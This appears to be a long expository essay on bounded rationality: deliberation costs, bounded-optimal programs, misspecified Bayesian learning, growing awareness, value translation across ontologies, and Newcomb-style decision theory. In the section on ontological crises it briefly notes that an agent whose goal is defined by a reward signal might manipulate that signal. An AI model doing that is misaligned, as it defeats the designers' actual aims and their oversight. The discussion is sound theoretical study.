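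Lipman's fixed point guarantees something close to as-if compliance. An agent who makes a wild guess because she wrongly thinks her calculator is broken has still chosen the option that seemed best to her. Lipman shows that the regress doesn't make the idea of optimal thinking incoherent, but a designer also needs some assurance that the agent's perceptions are accurate, which the fixed point doesn't provide.

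### Putting the cost inside the utility function

I. J. Good had proposed a simpler change to the theory. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes his 1971 definition of "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The agent still maximises expected utility, but that utility now includes any losses from thinking.

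Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass make this precise in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, where the agent chooses a Turing machine $M$ to maximise

$$\sum_{s} \Pr(s)\; u\big(s,\, M(s),\, C(M,s)\big).$$

Here $M(s)$ is the machine's output in state $s$ and $C(M,s)$ is the complexity of the computation, which could be its running time. Suppose someone without a computer has to say whether a large number is prime. He wins $1,000 if he is right, loses $1,000 if he is wrong, and gets $1 if he passes. The ordinary theory requires him to give the right answer. If the complexity of the computation lowers his utility, he can maximise expected utility by passing on all but the easiest numbers.

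The change also affects the value of information. Suppose a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. She has time to try $2^{20}$ of the $2^{40}$ possible combinations, so her chance of success is about one in a million and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If someone tells her the first 20 digits, she is certain to open the safe. Yet by the usual calculation this information is worthless, because it doesn't change the probability of any secret number. In Halpern and Pass's framework, it is worth almost $1,000,000.

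Some apparent biases are also optimal. Suppose an agent has to guess a yes-or-no fact and wins £1 if she is right. Each report she reads is correct 70% of the time, independently of the others, and takes effort she values at 10p. One report raises her chance of being right from 50% to 70%, so it is worth reading. Reading on until two reports confirm each other would take more effort than it is worth. She should therefore read one report, believe it and ignore the rest, even if the next ten would all have contradicted it. Halpern and Pass explain first-impression bias in this way, and polarisation similarly. Two people with slightly different starting opinions can read the same evidence and end up on opposite sides, because one of them becomes confident enough to stop before reaching the evidence that would have changed her mind.

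Under the ordinary theory, free information never hurts an agent who makes a decision on her own, because she can always ignore it. This is no longer true when processing information uses up resources. Suppose an email contains a fact worth £5 to the agent, and reading an email costs her £1. She reads it and gains £4. Now suppose nine useless emails arrive with it, and she can't tell which one is useful without reading them. Finding it would take 5.5 readings on average and cost £5.50, so she is better off reading none, and the extra emails leave her £4 worse off. The ordinary result still holds if she can discard the extra information for free, but here she would have to read the emails to know which ones to discard.

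All this keeps expected utility theory and makes its advice more sensible. It doesn't remove the regress, however. Halpern and Pass concede in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) that they assume agents understand the cost of each machine, and that calculating the probabilities may itself be costly. (Economic models of costly attention charge for information instead of computing time, and they lead to particular rules for random choice.)

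### Choosing a program instead of an act

Russell and Subramanian think that Good looked for the best choice in the wrong place. If an agent has to find the best sequence of computations for each decision, the search for that sequence can be extremely expensive. They propose to judge the program that produces all the agent's decisions. Their formula for bounded optimality picks the program with the best average result:

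$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} \;\sum_{E} p(E)\,V(l, M, E).$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the utility of everything that happens when the machine runs program $l$ in $E$. If the program spends time thinking about how to think, the delay affects what happens, so $V$ already accounts for the delay without another level of analysis.

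In chess, a program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, $2^{2^{26}}$, so at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. Bounded optimality, unlike exact compliance, is therefore always achievable in principle, although nobody knows which program achieves it for chess.

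Russell and Subramanian find the best program for a simpler case, a machine that sorts letters by postcode. It can run several recognition procedures in sequence, and when the next letter arrives, it acts on the result of the best procedure it has completed. The following figures are adapted from their example. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds, and the current letter counts as a failure if no procedure has finished by then.

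| Procedures run | Time needed | Accuracy when finished | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 second | 30% | 27% |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 50% | 25% |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 80% | 24% |
| Quick, then slow | 8 seconds | 80% | 37% |

The quick procedure gives the machine something to act on while the slow one runs. If the machine knew the deadline, it would do best to run only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. In a simulation with 40 neural networks, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived every ten seconds on average. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

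They also prove a guarantee for procedures that the designer has to learn from examples. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its accuracy is within $\epsilon_q$, then with high probability the resulting program falls short of the best program by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. This is a form of near-optimality measured against the best program rather than the best possible choice.

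Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every other program $l'$ and every complexity $n$ above $n_0$. $V^*$ is the worst result in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. In other words, a faster machine is all the program needs to match any rival.

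They then construct a program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the real deadline is $t$, the first program in this series with a deadline of at least $t$ has a deadline of less than $2t$, and the programs up to and including it take less than $4t$ in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them before $t$. (The factor is larger if the programs in the series are themselves only asymptotically optimal.) To know when to stop, the agent still needs either a signal that time is up or a target for how good its answer has to be.

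### Finding the best program

Bounded optimality removes the regress for the agent, who only has to run her program, but somebody still has to find that program. This is not entirely easy even for the letter sorter, because with $n$ procedures, up to $2^n$ sequences remain after ruling out those in an obviously bad order. Russell and Subramanian's general method avoids checking them all, but its running time depends on the total running time of the procedures. They concede that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve for a larger class of programs.

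The usual reply is that a designer can do the search once and use the result in many decisions. If a million hours of design work save a second on each of ten billion letters, they save the machines about 2.8 million hours in total. This is a good reason to look for a better program, but the designer still has to decide when to stop looking, so the regress now applies to her. She can justify a program by showing that it does well, but to show that it is bounded optimal she needs a proof that covers every alternative, and such proofs exist mainly for very small classes of programs.

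The standard also depends on the environment the designer has in mind. If the agent will only ever face the ten-item backpack, the best program prints "items 2, 5 and 8" without calculating anything, though it would be useless for any other backpack. A bounded-optimal program need not calculate expected utilities, and it may use different rules in different situations. The designer applies a fixed decision theory when she compares programs, but the agent that runs the best one may not follow any fixed theory. The asymptotic definition makes the choice of machine matter less, but it doesn't help if the designer is wrong about the environment.

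Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to the human mind. Their resource-rational analysis begins with the problem a person has to solve and a set of procedures her brain could plausibly run, each with its costs. The analyst works out which procedure gives the best results net of those costs, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. For example, someone may estimate a quantity by starting from a number she has just heard and adjusting it. Suppose she starts 16 units away from the truth, each adjustment halves her error, and an adjustment costs as much as 1.5 units of error. The first three adjustments remove 8, 4 and 2 units. The fourth would remove only 1, so she should stop while her estimate is still 2 units too close to where she started. A person who does this will look biased, though she has made the best use of her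 time. (Experiments on human planning test predictions of this kind.)

The philosopher Thomas Icard argues that this weakens a common reason for expecting minds to be Bayesian. If using computation carried no penalty, the best agent would update its beliefs by the laws of probability. When it does carry a penalty, the best program may or may not resemble a Bayesian one, depending on the size of the penalties. A related worry is that an analyst who can choose the penalties freely could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring the penalties separately, or by using the same ones to predict behaviour in several different tasks. Icard seems right to the extent that the approximate coherence of a bounded-optimal agent has to be shown for each set of penalties rather than assumed.

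The economist Reinhard Selten rejected optimising under constraints altogether. He argued that someone facing an unfamiliar problem has to invent a method, because she doesn't have a list of methods to choose from that shows how much effort each takes. She may also have several goals that she can't combine into one score. In Selten's own theory, she sets an aspiration level for each goal and raises or lowers it as she learns what is feasible. This is a serious objection to resource-rational analysis as an account of how people handle new problems, but it matters much less for the letter sorter, whose designer has a list of 40 networks.

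Thorstad (2022) argues in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that aspiration levels don't end the regress either, since the agent still has to decide where to set them and in what order to search. His main criticism is that a good procedure doesn't guarantee a rational act. A traveller might book the first hotel she finds that costs under $150, has three stars, offers breakfast and is within five miles of her conference. This may be a sensible way to choose, but it could lead her to reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and book a mediocre one for $149. Many theorists, including Simon, would call the booking rational because it came from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad thinks it is irrational, and that the traveller would change it if someone showed her the other hotel.

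He proposes judging each level separately. The booking is rational only if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and the procedure is rational only if no other procedure has a higher expected utility, counting the time and effort of using it. The regress is then no longer a conceptual problem, because the levels don't all have to be solved together. People face only the first few, and each is an ordinary decision problem.

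This fits Russell and Subramanian's definition. They call the program optimal and don't claim that each of its acts is the best available. But separating the levels doesn't make any of them easier to solve. Choosing a procedure may be a well-defined problem and still take longer to solve than the traveller has.

### Language models that choose how much to reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every extra step takes time and costs money. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a router to send each question either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. The router has to use much less computation than the reasoning it might save, so it can't work out the exact value of thinking and has to rely on an estimate learned in advance. Similarly, the letter sorter's designer does the computationally demanding comparison before the machine is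 switched on.

*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) extends the comparison of benefits and drawbacks to agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Such an agent can reason further, call a tool, gather more evidence or check whether its last action worked. According to the paper, not all of these are purely internal computations. The agent may have to interact with a page to see its current state, and a tool may return information and carry out actions at the same time. The standard definition of the value of a computation assumes that computing has no external effects. An agent that checks whether an order went through by submitting it again might buy the product twice, so its estimate of the check's value has to include those effects as well as the information gained. In the paper, this comparison is only a perspective on design. Separate rules determine what the agent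 does, and they are not claimed to be optimal.

Learned estimates can also fail on questions that look easier than they are. In a well-known human example that Thorstad discusses, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that their decision not to think harder may have been reasonable, because always checking quick answers would take too much effort, but that their answer is still irrational. The same trade-off applies to a router, which can save computation only by sending some questions to the fast model, and this will occasionally let through a wrong answer that more thought would have corrected.

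## When the agent's description of the world is coarse, wrong or changing

An agent with limited time can also go wrong before she calculates anything, when she lists her options, the states the world might be in and the outcomes she cares about. Her list may be too coarse, it may leave out the truth, or she may have to replace it while she is still using it. We can call this ontological noise, although the term isn't established. It differs from error in her probabilities, because someone who has never considered rain has no probability of rain to correct, unlike someone who thinks rain is 30% likely when the evidence supports 50%. It also differs from random error in estimated values, which tends to average out over many estimates.

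### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gives the example of an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl. You can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states, because the sixth egg is either good or rotten. If you aren't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage adds that question to the description, which makes four states.

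Every further yes-or-no question can double the number of states again. At the extreme, a person would make a single decision in her life, a complete plan for how to live it, covering everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, and thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People therefore use small worlds, which they get from larger ones by ignoring some distinctions between states. If you care only about the one brown egg in a dozen, your state "the brown egg is rotten" covers $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ states of the full dozen. Savage couldn't give general criteria for choosing a small world, and suspected the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

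A bad choice can reverse a preference. Savage mentions a man called Jones who is choosing between a sedan and a convertible at the same price. Suppose Jones considers only whether the summer will be warm (60%) or cool (40%). He gives the convertible a utility of 10 in a warm summer and 2 in a cool one, and the sedan 6 in either. The convertible wins, with an expected utility of 6.8 against 6. Then he remembers that half of all warm summers are wet:

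| | Warm and dry (30%) | Warm and wet (30%) | Cool (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Sedan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Now the sedan wins. Jones's probabilities were right both times. His mistake was to picture a dry summer when he gave "convertible in a warm summer" a utility of 10. The average over dry and wet summers is 5.5, and with that number he would have preferred the sedan from the start. In general, splitting a state $s$ into finer states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ leaves every expected utility unchanged if, for each option $a$,

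$$u(a,s) = \sum_i \Pr(s_i \mid s, a)\; u(a, s_i).$$

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory builds this averaging in. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of it, the value of a proposition is the weighted average of its values over any partition, so it doesn't matter how finely the agent divides the possibilities. According to *Decision theory and partition dependence*, a question on an online forum, James Joyce's causal decision theory is also independent of the partition, while David Lewis's and Jordan Howard Sobel's versions need a suitable one. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives Lewis's condition for a "rich" set of states, which "warm" doesn't meet in the convertible example, that once we know the act and the state, further information about how outcomes depend on acts must not change the value.

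Independence of the partition doesn't solve Jones's problem, and Joyce treats the relation between small worlds and the "grand world" as a separate difficulty. The formula guarantees that coarse and fine utilities agree if Jones has both and they are coherent. But to get the 5.5 by calculation he has to think about rain, which the small world was supposed to spare him. (He could also get it from experience, if he had owned convertibles through many warm summers and remembered how much he enjoyed them on average.)

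*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) concludes that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility when the agent has modelled every uncertainty, but not in a small world. For example, someone considering buying shares in her employer who leaves her salary out of the description won't notice that she could lose both at once. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) goes further and argues that people construct small worlds, and that an expected utility analysis in one of them is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gamble in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. Jones's first analysis seems to fit this description, because the calculation was valid but assumed a summer without rain.

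A limited agent can still have a guarantee of near-optimality if she can put a bound on what she has left out. Suppose none of her coarse utilities differs from the correct average by more than $\delta$. Then her choice falls short of the best by at most $2\delta$, because at worst she overrates the option she picks by $\delta$ and underrates the best one by $\delta$. More computation helps here, since she can split the states that seem most likely to matter and reduce $\delta$. But she can't split them all, and to know which ones matter she already needs some idea of what is inside them. (People and language models may also choose differently when someone merely rewords the options, but a new wording need not add any distinctions.)

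### When the truth isn't on the list

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) calls a learning situation a small world if the agent knows its full structure, and a large world if she may have failed to anticipate something relevant. In a large world, the truth may lie outside all her hypotheses, in which case her model is called misspecified.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, a 30% chance of heads and an 80% chance, and starts with equal confidence in each. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by

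$$\frac{0.3^{50} \times 0.7^{50}}{0.8^{50} \times 0.2^{50}} \approx 800{,}000.$$

She is now almost certain of something false. If someone offers her 35p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, she will sell it expecting to make 5p, but she will lose 15p on average. Yet her beliefs are coherent. Her prices for heads and tails add up to £1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her, and she updated exactly as the theory requires.

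In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's probability concentrates on whichever of her hypotheses are closest to the truth. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the hypothesis. Here it is about 0.09 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.22 for the 80% one. If the two hypotheses had been 25% and 75%, they would have been equally close, and the agent would never have settled. The odds between them are 3 to the power of the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 100 tosses, this difference is typically about 10, so she would favour one of them by roughly 59,000 to one, and later tosses could make her just as confident of the other.

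The hypothesis closest to the truth may also lead the agent to a bad decision. Suppose floods occur on one day in 1,000, and daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. One hypothesis gets the temperatures right but puts the flood rate at one day in 100,000. The other gets the flood rate right but predicts temperatures 0.3 degrees too high. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.0036 and 0.005 a day, so in the long run the agent will come to believe the first. She will then refuse £1,000 of flood cover at 10p a day, although it is worth £1 a day on average. Bayesian updating favours the hypothesis that best predicts the data as a whole, including data that don't affect which choice is best.

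Bayesian updating sometimes fails to settle even on the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted standard linear models, which assume that every observation is equally noisy, to data in which some observations were noisier than others. As they added data, Bayesian updating put its probability on models with more and more dimensions. They also showed that the standard theorems about consistency under misspecification don't apply to this ordinary kind of regression.

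Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the agent learn more slowly. The agent raises the likelihood in Bayes' theorem to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, which their method chooses from the data. With $\eta = 0.1$, the odds of 800,000 to one for the coin shrink to about four to one, and the agent's probability of heads is about 0.40 instead of 0.30. With a fixed $\eta$, however, that probability would still sink to 0.30 after enough tosses. Grünwald and van Ommen call the results on their own data "quite encouraging". Statisticians have proposed several other repairs, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites methods that condition on only part of the information in the data.

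An agent who uses such a learning rate no longer updates by Bayes' theorem. In principle, a bookmaker who knows her updating rule in advance could exploit the difference. Like an agent who follows Camara's greedy rule, she gives up some coherence and may get better results.

The agent with the coin did every calculation exactly, so doing them faster wouldn't have helped. She could have used computation to check whether her favoured hypothesis fits the data at all. If the chance of heads were 30%, the probability of 50 or more heads in 100 tosses would be less than one in 10,000. But applying Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses on her list with one another. It doesn't include this check or produce a new hypothesis if the check fails.

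### Adding new possibilities

Suppose she does think of something new. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that her new probabilities should keep the old ones in proportion. If $P$ is her probability function before the discovery and $P^+$ the one after it, then for any two old, incompatible possibilities $A$ and $B$ with positive probability,

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

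They called this reverse Bayesianism, because if the agent supposes that none of the new possibilities is true, she gets her old probabilities back. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate it with a trip to the cinema. You think tonight's film is a thriller (say 60%) or a comedy (40%). Then you realise that it could be a drama. If you give drama 20%, the rule requires you to reduce thriller to 48% and comedy to 32%. This is an expansion of your possibilities. Realising instead that the film's language might be easy or difficult would be a refinement, because it splits the old possibilities without adding any outside them.

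The rule doesn't determine how much probability drama should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption to narrow this down. The rule also barely restricts choices. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proved that Karni and Vierø's model lets an agent's preferences between actions reverse arbitrarily when new consequences appear, even if an observer can work out how the agent ranks the consequences. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

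Steele and Stefánsson argue that a rational agent may break the rule. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair, not just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This new possibility should make an affair less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio changes. A refinement can have the same effect. When you realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult, you may also reflect that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chose an easy film. If you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

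One could defend the rule by splitting such cases into two steps. You first become aware of the party and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens at the second step to justify a change of mind. They also consider a weaker rule, which keeps your old probabilities fixed supposing that one of the old possibilities is true. For a refinement, this supposition is trivially true, so the weaker rule has the same counterexamples. For an expansion, they leave open whether a rational agent could break the weaker rule.

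Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two cases that look alike but call for different revisions. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, you are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you discover that some coins show Stonehenge instead. With made-up numbers for the new possibilities, sensible revisions might be:

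| | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord: 50% → 40% | Bob: 50% → 40% | Another tenant: 20% |
| Coin | Heads: 50% → 50% | Lion: 50% → 40% | Stonehenge: 10% |

In the singer case, the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob stays the same, and the probability that the singer is a tenant rises. In the coin case, the ratio between the probabilities of heads and tails has to stay the same, so all of Stonehenge's 10% comes from the lion's probability. Before the discovery, the two cases had the same probabilities and the same logical relations, with "tenant" equivalent to "Bob" and "tails" equivalent to "lion". No rule that uses only this information can give both answers.

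Mahtani concludes that you had attitudes to the new possibilities before you consciously considered them. Learning that Bob's flat has another tenant would hardly surprise you if you had just met him and the flat looked like shared housing, but it would astonish you if you had visited often and nobody had ever mentioned one. On this view, many apparent discoveries are ordinary learning by an agent whose conscious beliefs are only part of what she believes. This explains the examples well, but it requires the agent to have background knowledge about things like flats and coins, which is much more than a table of explicit probabilities.

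Another suggestion is to include "something else" in every list from the beginning, so that the agent always has some probability to give to a discovery. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that she can make much sense of an option whose content she can't specify, and deny that rationality requires her to have one. Even if she has one, it doesn't determine whether the probability she gives to Stonehenge should be taken from heads.

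### Decision trees that grow

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) assumes that no agent ever has a complete list of possibilities. Its example is Homer's story of the Sirens. A sailor who has never heard of them thinks he can either pass near their island and get home early or take a detour and get home late. If getting home early is worth 8 to him and getting home late is worth 5, he sails near the island, hears the singing and dies. The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, which adds a branch to his decision tree. She then adds more options by telling him that the crew can block their ears with wax and that he can have himself tied to the mast, so that he hears the song and survives.

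A limited agent has to cut off her decision tree somewhere. Hammond proposes that at each cut she attach a "subjective evaluation", her estimate of the expected utility that a full analysis of the missing part would give. She can then maximise expected utility in the remaining tree. After each decision she drops the branches that are no longer possible, uses the time this saves to extend the others, and decides again. He argues that satisficing makes more sense for choosing how detailed a model to build than for choosing an option within it.

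These evaluations let an agent allow for dangers she can't name. If strange islands have a bad reputation, a sailor might give "sail near the island" a value of 4 instead of 8, and take the detour even if she has never heard of the Sirens. The same method gives some support to caution about irreversible decisions. Suppose draining a marsh is worth 10 and keeping it is worth 9. A 10% chance that someone will discover a use for the marsh worth 20 raises the value of keeping it to 10.1.

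The weakness is that the estimates can be anything. A sailor who values every unfamiliar route at zero and never leaves the harbour also maximises expected utility in his truncated tree. Hammond acknowledges that full rationality would require justified evaluations, utilities and probabilities. Simulating many continuations, as chess programs do, can improve the estimates. Chess suits this method because its rules already imply every possible continuation, so more computation will uncover what the player has missed. Odysseus, however, couldn't have deduced the Sirens from his charts and needed Kirke to tell him about them.

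Hammond's framework obeys reverse Bayesianism, because an agent who supposes that none of the additions occurs gets her old probabilities back. Hammond accepts that Steele and Stefánsson's examples show the limits of considering only changes of this kind in trees where every probability is positive.

### Carrying values over to a new model

A new description can also leave the agent's goals undefined, which de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* describes an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and whose programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. It has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan.

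Defining the goal entirely by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, avoids the problem because the agent's sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because the designers care about the room, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead.

His alternative is to match the states of the two models. He looks for a function $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s$, a probability distribution over old states $t$. The new utility is then

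$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

A program searches for $\phi$ together with a second function that translates in the other direction. It translates a state from one model into the other, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the first model's prediction. It does the same for what the agent would perceive, and adjusts both functions to minimize the total Kullback–Leibler divergence.

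De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matched the new middle place about equally with the old second and third places. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as one would hope.

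But this example is easy because the agent can see where the ends are. If it had valued only the second place from the left, the new middle place would get a utility of about 0.5, and nothing in the original goal supports that number. The search also found several local optima, so another run could give a different translation. And since the method ignores the states' labels by design, it can't distinguish two states that play the same role. Suppose two sealed boxes look the same and respond identically to everything the agent does, but the designer cares about the contents of only one. Swapping them gives an equally good match, so the agent could value the wrong box.

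De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. More computation would help with the intractability, because the agent could find a better match by the chosen criterion, but it wouldn't show that the criterion preserves what the designer cared about. The agent may need to think about its values as well as the facts, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility under quite general conditions. This result gives the agent a reason to reflect before acting, but it doesn't determine which translation the agent should choose.

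### Coherence before and after a change

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences over one fixed set of lotteries. When Odysseus learns about the Sirens, the set grows to include lotteries that can end in his dying on the island or hearing the song. The axioms require his preferences over the larger set to be coherent, but any utilities for the new outcomes would satisfy them. Hammond further assumes that the agent keeps her old utilities and adds new ones. This is sensible, but she would satisfy the axioms equally well if she revised all her utilities.

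The same is true when one outcome turns out to be several. If Jones values a convertible in a warm summer at 5.5, his utilities for the finer outcomes could be 10 when it is dry and 1 when it is wet, or 6 and 5. Both pairs average 5.5, but they lead to different choices once he can check the forecast before deciding which car to rent.

An agent can therefore comply with expected utility theory at every moment and still lose money because of the order in which she thinks of things. Suppose Jones owns the sedan, and a dealer offers to swap it for the convertible for $50. Jones hasn't thought about rain, so he accepts. The dealer then mentions wet summers, and Jones pays another $50 to swap back. His preferences contained no cycle at either time, although the trades look like a money pump. An agent who learns by Bayes' theorem can allow in advance for what she might find out, and so avoid paying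 for swaps that she expects to reverse. Jones couldn't do this, because his description of the world didn't include rain. With more time he might have thought of it himself, since he already knew that warm summers can be wet. But if the dealer knew something that Jones didn't already know, extra time to calculate would help Jones much less than advice from someone with no stake in the sale.

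## Agents that are predicted, and agents that change themselves

An agent's description of the world often has to include the agent itself, because other people and programs act on what they expect it to do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action avoid this by treating the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. Without that assumption, even unlimited computation may not be enough to guarantee that an agent follows a fixed decision theory.

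Suppose a computer program can choose between a safe option, which pays 50p, and a bet. The bet pays £1 if a copy of the program, run on this same problem, picks the safe option, and nothing otherwise. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, call this the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

If the program is deterministic, the copy picks whatever the program picks. If they both pick the safe option, the bet is worth £1, and the standard theory requires the program to take the bet. If they both take the bet, it is worth nothing, and the theory requires the safe option. A program that had the correct value of both options and always picked the more valuable one would therefore have to pick the option it doesn't pick. This is a contradiction, so exact compliance is impossible here however much time or memory the program has.

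The contradiction disappears if the program can toss a coin whose result the copy doesn't share. If it picks each option half the time, both are worth 50p on average, so neither choice is a mistake. But it earns no more this way than by always taking the safe option, and a deterministic program can't toss such a coin.

Many people will say that the program should take the 50p, since a program that takes the bet never wins it. They deny that the bet was worth £1 when the program turned it down, because if the program had taken the bet, the copy would have taken it too, and the bet would have paid nothing. The leading decision theories disagree about whether an agent may reason this way.

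### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example of the disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

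Under three decision theories, the agent maximises expected utility, which we can measure in dollars here, but each theory uses different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the million is in the box given her choice. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one.

Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her choice can cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the probability $p$ that it contains the million is the same whatever she does. Taking only that box has an expected value of $p$ × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes adds $1,000, so she takes both.

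*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that she ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure. If the procedure outputs "one box", the model almost certainly will too, and the box will be full, so she takes one box.

The functional theory sometimes disagrees with the evidential one. The smoking lesion problem imagines a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but a functional agent does, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of her decisions. In another problem, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 when they reach the city. The driver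 can't make her pay but can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Parfit's driver, once in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, causal and evidential agents who can predict their own behavior know they won't pay the driver once they reach the city. They can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert.

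Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the functional theory is better because its followers get more of what they want. Causal theorists such as James Joyce reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to act irrationally. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the causal answer by describing predictors that could exist. With these sums, the evidential theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a predictor could reach that accuracy by using statistical patterns in people's choices. Neal argues that the agent should take both boxes from such a predictor, because nothing she thinks can affect the contents.

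According to Neal, a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she was the simulation, choosing one box would cause the predictor to fill the real box, so even causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. This argument seems good when the agent is a program that anyone can copy, provided the copy cares about what the original receives.

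*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) raises a more direct objection to the causal theory by describing a scenario in which its followers choose to make a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since she expected him to buy at most one, at least one box is full. The buyer must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a 50% or better chance of being full. By the causal theory, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of being full, so he loses 25 cents on average. An evidential agent would buy nothing.

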